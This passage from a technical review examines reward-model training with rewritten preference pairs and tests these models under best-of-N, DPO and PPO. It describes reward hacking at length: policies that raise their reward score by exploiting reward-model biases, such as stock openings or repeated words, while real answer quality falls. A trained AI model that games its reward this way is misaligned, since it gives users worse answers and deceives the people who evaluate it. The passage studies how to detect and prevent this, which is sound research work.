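Bharadwaj and colleagues measured bias with double rewrites but appear to have trained on single rewrites of the rejected answers. The losing answer was GPT-4o's rewrite in every pair for length, vagueness and sycophancy, and in three-quarters of the pairs for structure and jargon. If GPT-4o's style doesn't predict the winner in the remaining quarter, a reward model that relies only on that style would still be right on 87.5% of the structure and jargon pairs.

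Their tests couldn't have shown whether the reward models learned a general penalty for GPT-4o's habits, because both answers in each test pair came from GPT-4o and the penalty would largely cancel out. This supports their main result, since such a penalty can't easily explain why the models chose jargon less often after training. But the models may also have learned to mark down clean, GPT-4o-like prose, and the RewardBench average is too coarse to rule that out.

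The pairs from He and colleagues have the same weakness, although they were mixed equally with ordinary pairs. Ordinary pairs dilute the signal, but they counteract it only if the rewriter's habits are more common in the chosen answers than in the rejected ones. That is plausible when a strong language model wrote many of the chosen answers, and a developer could check whether it is true.

OffsetBias is the closest thing to an example of leakage in a reward model, since GPT-4 or Claude wrote every rejected answer in its training data. Reber and colleagues compared it with FsfairX, the model it was based on, and concluded that it had reduced length bias by less than it first appeared and might have begun to penalise complexity. A penalty on the style of GPT-4 and Claude could explain this, as well as the model's lower scores for openings such as "Sure". A deliberate penalty on polished wrong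 answers could also explain these results, and nobody has separated the two effects.

Crome is better protected because Srivastava and colleagues upgrade rejected answers as well as degrading chosen ones, so before any filtering, rewrites are preferred about as often as they are rejected. Reusing these pairs as ties under unrelated prompts also discourages any fixed bonus or penalty for the rewriter's style. But a rewriter may write differently when told to improve an answer than when told to damage it. Even with balanced pairs, a reward model could learn to reward the careful phrasing of upgrades and penalise the clumsy phrasing of degradations.

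The filter can also upset the balance. Suppose an ordinary reward model gives higher scores to the rewriter's style. It will rank most upgrades correctly and with confidence, so the filter drops them. It will be less confident about degradations, where the rewrite is the worse response, so more of these survive. If the filter keeps 20 of 100 upgrades and 40 of 100 degradations, the rewrite loses in two-thirds of the remaining pairs. A reward model that detected only the rewriter's style would fit these pairs best by subtracting 0.69 from the score of any response in that style. Some of this penalty usefully corrects the original preference, but nothing ensures that the correction is the right size.

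RRM's mismatched-prompt pairs avoid the problem because they use existing answers. *DynaCF* avoids it because fixed rules make the edits and the edited answers have no labels of their own. The rules still leave regularities, such as a complete absence of bold type. Accuracy fell slightly in the version of *DynaCF* that also trained on the edited answers as winners. The reward model could have learned to favour these regularities, but the drop may have other causes.

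### Remedies

Developers can use RATE's method to build training pairs as well as to measure bias. For a style-only pair, they would use the first and second rewrites, not the original.

Suppose a reward model gives 1 point for bullet points and 0.5 for the rewriter's habits. If a plain original and its rewrite as a list are labeled a tie, their scores initially differ by 1.5. If training changes both weights equally, it stops when they add up to zero, at 0.25 for bullet points and −0.25 for the rewriter's habits. Part of the bonus for bullet points remains, but the new penalty on the habits offsets it. If both answers are rewrites, they differ only in the bullet points, so training on the tie removes the whole bonus. The 0.5 for the rewriter's habits stays, but training on a tie between an original answer and a plain paraphrase of it can remove that too.

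For pairs like those of Bharadwaj and colleagues, the developer would also rewrite the chosen answer, adding the feature and then removing it. This is cheap: Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to rewrite 25,000 reviews twice each. The greater risk is that an extra rewrite could drop a key fact from the chosen answer, which might then no longer be the better of the two. Reber and colleagues tested double rewriting for measurement, but no published experiment appears to compare single and double rewrites as training data for a reward model.

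Another option, which takes less compute, is to rewrite the chosen answer in half of the pairs and the rejected answer in the other half, so that both sides contain rewritten text. To penalise jargon, for example, a developer could add jargon to some rejected answers and remove it from some chosen ones. This works only if the rewriter leaves similar traces when it adds a feature and when it removes one, as in RATE's first assumption. Crome balances its pairs this way, but Srivastava and colleagues don't test the balancing separately from the rest of the method.

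**Using several rewriters.** If four models do the rewriting, no single model's favourite phrases predict the label. But the models may share habits, as the detector that transferred from Qwen to Gemini shows. If all four rewrite only rejected answers, a machine-edited style still predicts rejection. Crome still beat RRM on average when Gemma replaced Gemini as the rewriter, but Srivastava and colleagues didn't mix the two. The closest test of mixing comes from Habibullah and colleagues, who varied the prompts used to write the test documents. This removed less than two-fifths of the advantage from training on similar rewrites.

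**Making smaller edits.** Habibullah and colleagues' detector was close to chance on small edits, so the method of He and colleagues, which quotes the relevant phrases and changes mainly those, should leave fewer traces than rewriting the whole answer. *VoirDire* (2026), which uses rewrites to correct the biases of language models acting as judges, finds in its analysis that a method can tolerate some unintended changes if their effects are small compared with the intended change. A rewriter that adds one technical term and rephrases every sentence does badly by that standard.

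**Testing for the signature.** A developer can check for leakage before training, but the obvious test is misleading. A classifier trained to predict the label from the constructed pairs would succeed by detecting jargon, which is supposed to predict the label. The classifier needs to learn the rewriter's style from something else:

1. Have the rewriter paraphrase a few thousand ordinary answers without adding or removing any feature.
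2. Train a simple word-based classifier to tell the paraphrases from the originals, and test it on answers to new prompts.
3. Score both answers in every constructed pair, and count how often the rejected one looks more like the rewriter's work.

If the result is near 50%, the style this classifier detects doesn't predict the label, but at 80% a reward model could gain a margin of up to 1.39 from that style. The developer should first remove accidental differences in formatting. In Habibullah and colleagues' data, 64% of the human problems began with the header "Problem:" and almost none of the rewrites did. With the header and a few image markers left in, the detector scored higher on their own data, at 96.9%, but was worse at recognising Gemini's rewrites.

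This classifier will miss some signatures, since Sun and colleagues' larger model did better than their word-based one. The developer can also check without a classifier, by using the reward model to score each original and its paraphrase before and after training on the constructed pairs. If training lowers the paraphrases' scores by half a point on average relative to the originals, the model has learned to penalise the rewriter's style. Habibullah and colleagues ran both kinds of check on mathematics text and search models, but nobody appears to have published either for a reward model trained on constructed pairs.

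## What happens when a language model is optimised against the reward model

Benchmarks test a reward model on answers chosen in advance. During optimisation, the policy generates new answers, and training shifts it towards whatever the reward model scores too highly, including features that the constructed pairs did not cover. A reward model can therefore do well on a benchmark and still produce a bad policy.

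### Why benchmark accuracy is weak evidence

Suppose a reward model adds 1 point to the score of any answer containing a certain odd phrase, and one answer in 1,000 contains it. About six pairs in a benchmark of 3,000 would include the phrase. Even if the bonus made the model wrong on all six, its accuracy would fall by only 0.2 percentage points.

Reinforcement learning can make the phrase far more common. It usually maximises the average score minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from where it started. The ideal solution gives each answer a probability proportional to

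π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

where π₀ is the original policy. If a feature adds b to the score and is unrelated to everything else that affects it, this solution multiplies the feature's odds by exp(b/β). With b = 1 and β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, and the phrase goes from 0.1% of answers to 96%.

If constructed pairs halve the bonus, the share of answers containing the phrase falls from 96% to 13%. But halving β as well lets the policy move further, which brings the share back to 96%. So a less biased reward model may still be exploitable with more optimisation.

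In published results, too, a less accurate reward model has led to a better policy. Liu and colleagues trained a small reward model with RRM's borrowed answers, and it scored 72.3% on RewardBench, while their large ordinary reward model scored 80.6%. Each model then picked the best of 64 answers to every AlpacaEval prompt. The small model's picks had a length-controlled win rate of 60.4%, compared with 40.5% for the large model's. Without the length control, the win rates were about the same (56.5% and 57.6%), although the small model's picks were 38% shorter.

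### Best-of-N

In the main comparison, also on AlpacaEval, both reward models had 9 billion parameters and chose among answers from the same policy, Gemma-2-9b-it.

| Reward model | N | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8 | 36.87 | 50.14 | 3,072 |
| RRM | 8 | 47.68 | 53.19 | 1,770 |
| Ordinary | 64 | 40.52 | 57.62 | 2,992 |
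| RRM | 64 | 62.82 | 63.03 | 1,770 |

At N = 64, RRM gained 22 points with AlpacaEval's statistical correction for length and 5 without it. The 5-point gain is more convincing because it doesn't depend on that correction. RRM's picks won more often even though they were 41% shorter and the judge tends to favour long answers.

Increasing the number of candidates from N = 8 to N = 64 also raised RRM's length-controlled win rate by 15 points, but raised the ordinary model's by less than 4.

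Best-of-N is a mild test, though, because it can only select answers that the policy already produces. A phrase that occurs in one answer in 1,000 appears in about 6% of batches of 64, so best-of-64 would seldom select it even if the reward model badly overrated it.

Srivastava and colleagues tested Crome on the 2,985 prompts in RewardBench. Gemma-2-9b-it again wrote the candidate responses, and GPT-4 compared Crome's pick with another reward model's. The table gives the results against an ordinary reward model. The last column leaves out ties.

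| N | Crome wins (%) | Ordinary model wins (%) | Ties (%) | Crome's share of decided comparisons (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28.1 | 13.9 | 58.1 | 67 |
| 8 | 34.3 | 17.2 | 48.4 | 67 |
| 16 | 39.9 | 20.5 | 39.5 | 66 |
| 32 | 44.8 | 21.9 | 33.3 | 67 |

Crome's advantage was large and held up as N grew, but it didn't increase. Crome won about two-thirds of the decided comparisons at every N, and its win rate rose because there were fewer ties. Ties probably became rarer because two reward models are less likely to pick the same answer from 32 candidates than from four. Srivastava and colleagues argue that consistent gains as N grows show robustness to rare style features, which are more likely to appear in a large batch.

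The results against RRM were almost identical, with Crome's win rate rising from 28.0% to 45.5%. This suggests that RRM's picks were no better than the ordinary model's here, which is hard to reconcile with RRM's results on AlpacaEval. Unlike the AlpacaEval results, these win rates have no length control, so a judge that favours long answers would score RRM lower for picking short ones. Srivastava and colleagues also trained RRM on far less data than Liu and colleagues did.

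Two further tests depend less on a judge's taste. On WildGuardTest, a set of harmful and harmless requests, Crome's picks complied with harmful requests less often than either other model's, and the gap widened as N grew. Crome's picks refused harmless requests about as often as the other models' did, so the improvement didn't come from refusing everything. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers, Crome's picks were right more often than the other models' across the values of N. Style doesn't affect whether an answer is correct, so this is good evidence that Crome selects better content. The result doesn't show how much of the gain came from ignoring style and how much from noticing errors.

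Wu and colleagues used best-of-64 to test their penalty for scoring an answer and its paraphrase differently. The reward model trained with the penalty was less accurate than the standard one on the original RewardBench items, but the answers it chose won up to 59% of direct comparisons with the standard model's choices. The advantage remained when they fine-tuned the policy on the chosen answers and sampled from it once per prompt. It also remained under a stricter control for length.

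Llama-3-70B-Instruct was both the judge and the model that wrote the training paraphrases, which is a weakness. If the standard reward model gave lower scores to Llama's phrasing, the penalty would have reduced that bias, and a Llama judge might rate the result higher because of its style. Using a judge from another model family would be a simple way to check this.

### Direct preference optimisation

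In DPO, a reward model can label the preference pairs. Liu and colleagues had Gemma-2-9b-it write five answers to each prompt, used a reward model to pick the best and the worst, and trained the policy on those two for at most two passes through the data. They compared four reward models, including ODIN, which scores length separately, and RRM without ties. MT-Bench is a set of two-turn conversations that a language model scores out of 10.

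| Reward model | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) | Length (characters) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 33.46 | 41.07 | 2,416 | 7.27 |
| ODIN | 48.29 | 37.13 | 1,559 | 8.39 |
| RRM | 52.49 | 43.31 | 1,723 | 8.31 |
| RRM without ties | 51.73 | 43.24 | 1,722 | 8.44 |

RRM raised the length-controlled win rate by 19 points but the raw win rate by only 2. ODIN, which corrects only for length, achieved 78% of the length-controlled gain and scored slightly higher than RRM on MT-Bench. Correcting for length alone was therefore enough to get most of the improvement on these tests. RRM's advantage over ODIN is clearest in the raw win rate, where it is 6 points ahead. That lead could come from weakening other artifacts, making more use of the prompt, or producing somewhat longer answers, which the judge prefers.

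Removing the ties changed very little. Liu and colleagues say it slightly hurt quality, which fits the AlpacaEval results, but the overall MT-Bench score went up. With 805 AlpacaEval prompts, a single win rate has a standard error of up to 1.8 points, so a difference of 0.8 points could easily be due to chance.

This fits poorly with the usual explanation of RRM, in which ties between two off-topic answers teach the model to ignore style. The pairs with one borrowed answer probably already teach much of this, since a model can't fit them by rewarding style alone. The ties also create most of the method's risks, such as teaching the model to treat a true and a false statement as equal. On this evidence, a developer using RRM could leave the ties out and lose little. The same may not be true of Crome, which has no other mismatched-prompt pairs and did much worse on Chat Hard without its ties.

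DPO is also a limited test of what a policy can exploit in a reward model. The reward model scored only answers that the policy wrote before training, so if the policy drifted towards a new pattern during training, the reward model could not reinforce it further.

### Proximal policy optimisation

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) runs a feedback loop in which the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes a limited change to the policy before the next round. Kim and colleagues used PPO to test reward models trained on their length-matched pairs. All the policies started from the same 3-billion-parameter model, and the comparison answers came from Llama 2 7B Chat, so the win rates aren't comparable with RRM's.

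| Policy | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) | Length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 16.97 | 25.71 | 2,061 |
| PPO with the ordinary reward model | 18.97 | 28.45 | 2,048 |
| PPO with ODIN | 12.19 | 11.34 | 1,026 |
| PPO with constructed pairs, first version | 37.18 | 32.55 | 1,118 |
| PPO with constructed pairs, second version | 36.06 | 30.69 | 1,072 |

One of the last two reward models was a retrained version of the ordinary one, and the other started from a base language model. The main results list 37.18% for the retrained version, but the table of individual runs lists it for the one that started from the base model. The discrepancy hardly matters because the results are so close.

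The length-controlled win rate nearly doubled, from 18.97% to 37.18%. The raw rate rose by only 4 points, which is small compared with the variation between runs. The policy before PPO had raw win rates of 31.6%, 23.9% and 21.7% in its three runs. Against a stronger opponent, Llama 3.1 8B, the length-controlled rate rose from 7.1% to 12.5% and the raw rate from 8.4% to 9.4%.

It's surprising that these reward models helped at all, since both scored close to chance on RewardBench.

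Shorter output probably explains part of the gain. The new policies' answers were a little over half as long, and the length-controlled measure gives credit for winning without extra length. A small model's text may also get worse as it gets longer, in which case stopping earlier would improve its answers even if the reward model did not measure quality at all.

The ODIN policy is a poor guide to what shortening alone would do. Its answers were just as short and it did far worse, which seems to count against this explanation, but Kim and colleagues trained it with different software and settings. They give its maximum response length in training as 128 tokens in one place and 1,024 in another. The policy also ended up worse than the one it started from, which suggests that the run went badly.

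The reward models may also be better than their benchmark scores suggest. RewardBench mostly compares answers from other, often stronger, models, whereas for PPO they only need to rank one small policy's own answers usefully. The retrained reward model had also improved on factual questions, which could have helped.

Neither explanation accounts for why the answers became so short. The two reward models had shown no preference for brevity on the Chatbot Arena pairs. They must have rewarded some feature that was stronger in this policy's shorter answers, but the published results don't identify it.

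A useful control would be to train a policy with a reward for brevity alone. Singhal and colleagues did the opposite, rewarding only length, and the resulting policy matched one trained with their learned reward model. If the brevity-only policy also reached a length-controlled win rate near 37%, there would be little reason to credit the constructed pairs for the quality of the answers.

### When training goes on for longer

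The most direct evidence against relying on added pairs comes from Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. They trained a 35-billion-parameter policy for 200 steps, with 512 answers per step, on two tasks whose answers cannot be checked automatically. The tasks were writing short stories and replying to patients in counselling conversations, the latter with a reward model trained on psychologists' preferences.

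In both tasks, the reward model's score kept rising while quality on a separate benchmark peaked and then fell. In counselling, quality fell from a peak of 3.69 out of 6 to 3.37 at the end of training. For stories, it fell from 58.9 out of 100 to 54.8. The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. By the end of training, nearly every story contained "galactic", whatever the prompt.

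Baldo and colleagues then tried to fix the counselling reward model with more data. A language model had already listed 20 bad habits that appeared during training, such as asking several questions at once or restating the patient's words at length. They used this list to build about 15,000 preference pairs from answers written during training, and added them to the original set of roughly 30,000. Accuracy on held-out preferences rose only from 78.48% to 78.61%. A new policy trained against the new reward model again improved at first and then got worse, while its reward kept rising. Most of the bad habits it developed were not on the first list.

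Each new pair consisted of two separate answers to the same prompt, rather than an answer and a minimal rewrite of it. The winner had none of the listed habits and scored in the top quarter under the original reward model, while the loser had at least one of the habits. The two could differ in content, length and much else, so the reward model could often fit the label without learning to penalise the habit. Choosing winners that the original model rated highly also tends to preserve its other biases. If it overrated a habit that nobody had listed, the winners would probably have plenty of it.

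Cleaner pairs would fix those problems, but not the main one, which is that the model can pick up habits the pairs don't target. The new habits were mostly different from the old ones, which suggests that the added pairs worked for at least some of the habits they targeted. A minimal rewrite that adds "Okay" to an answer would target that habit more precisely, but it would contain no information about habits that aren't on the list. The result therefore carries over fairly well to pairs built around named features, such as those of Bharadwaj and colleagues.

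It carries over less clearly to RRM and Crome, which need no list of style features. In principle, they could weaken a preference for "galactic" before any policy learned to exploit it. Baldo and colleagues didn't test either method, and their experiment covers only one task and one round of repair. But RRM and Crome also leave some style preferences in place, and long training could amplify them.

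Their own remedy is to keep updating the reward while the policy trains. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 recent answers and can propose one new penalty. A smaller model checks every answer against the current list, and each match lowers the answer's reward by half a point. With these penalties, final quality was 3.80 for counselling and 60.5 for stories. The method was still finding new habits in counselling at step 187, so pairs built from the habits visible at step 50 would have missed most of them.

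A developer could use constructed pairs and penalties together. The pairs would remove the biases that the developer can anticipate, and the penalties would catch those that appear only under optimisation. However, the penalties require a language model to check every answer, and they can't act on a habit until it has started to spread.

### Gaps in the policy tests

All the win rates above come from language-model judges, which have style biases of their own. The length control removes only the bias towards length. Since such judges can rate sycophantic answers higher than people do, a policy that became more flattering could gain on AlpacaEval without people liking its answers any better. Using several judges helps only if their biases differ. Baldo and colleagues rescored their counselling conversations with two more language models and found the same decline, which makes it unlikely that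 one judge's bias caused it but doesn't rule out a bias that all the judges share.

Measuring the policy's style directly would avoid much of this problem. Liu et al. and Kim et al. report the length of their trained policies' answers, and a program could just as easily count lists, bold type, stock openings and technical terms. A reward model with less length bias might have produced policies that use twice as many bullet points, and a win rate wouldn't show that increase.

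The policies were also small and are now old. RRM and Crome used a 9-billion-parameter model from 2024, and Kim and colleagues used a 3-billion-parameter one from 2023. A stronger policy can write a wider range of answers, so it has more ways to exploit flaws in the reward model. It may also gain less from a reward model that mainly discourages rambling.

Short training is probably the most serious gap. In the counselling experiment, quality rose before it fell, so a test that stopped near the peak would have recorded a success. Best-of-64 and a single round of DPO may stop well before the peak. A better test would train the same policy against each reward model for hundreds of steps and use people or checkable tasks to measure when quality starts to fall. If constructed pairs make a reward model harder to exploit, quality should fall later or not at all.
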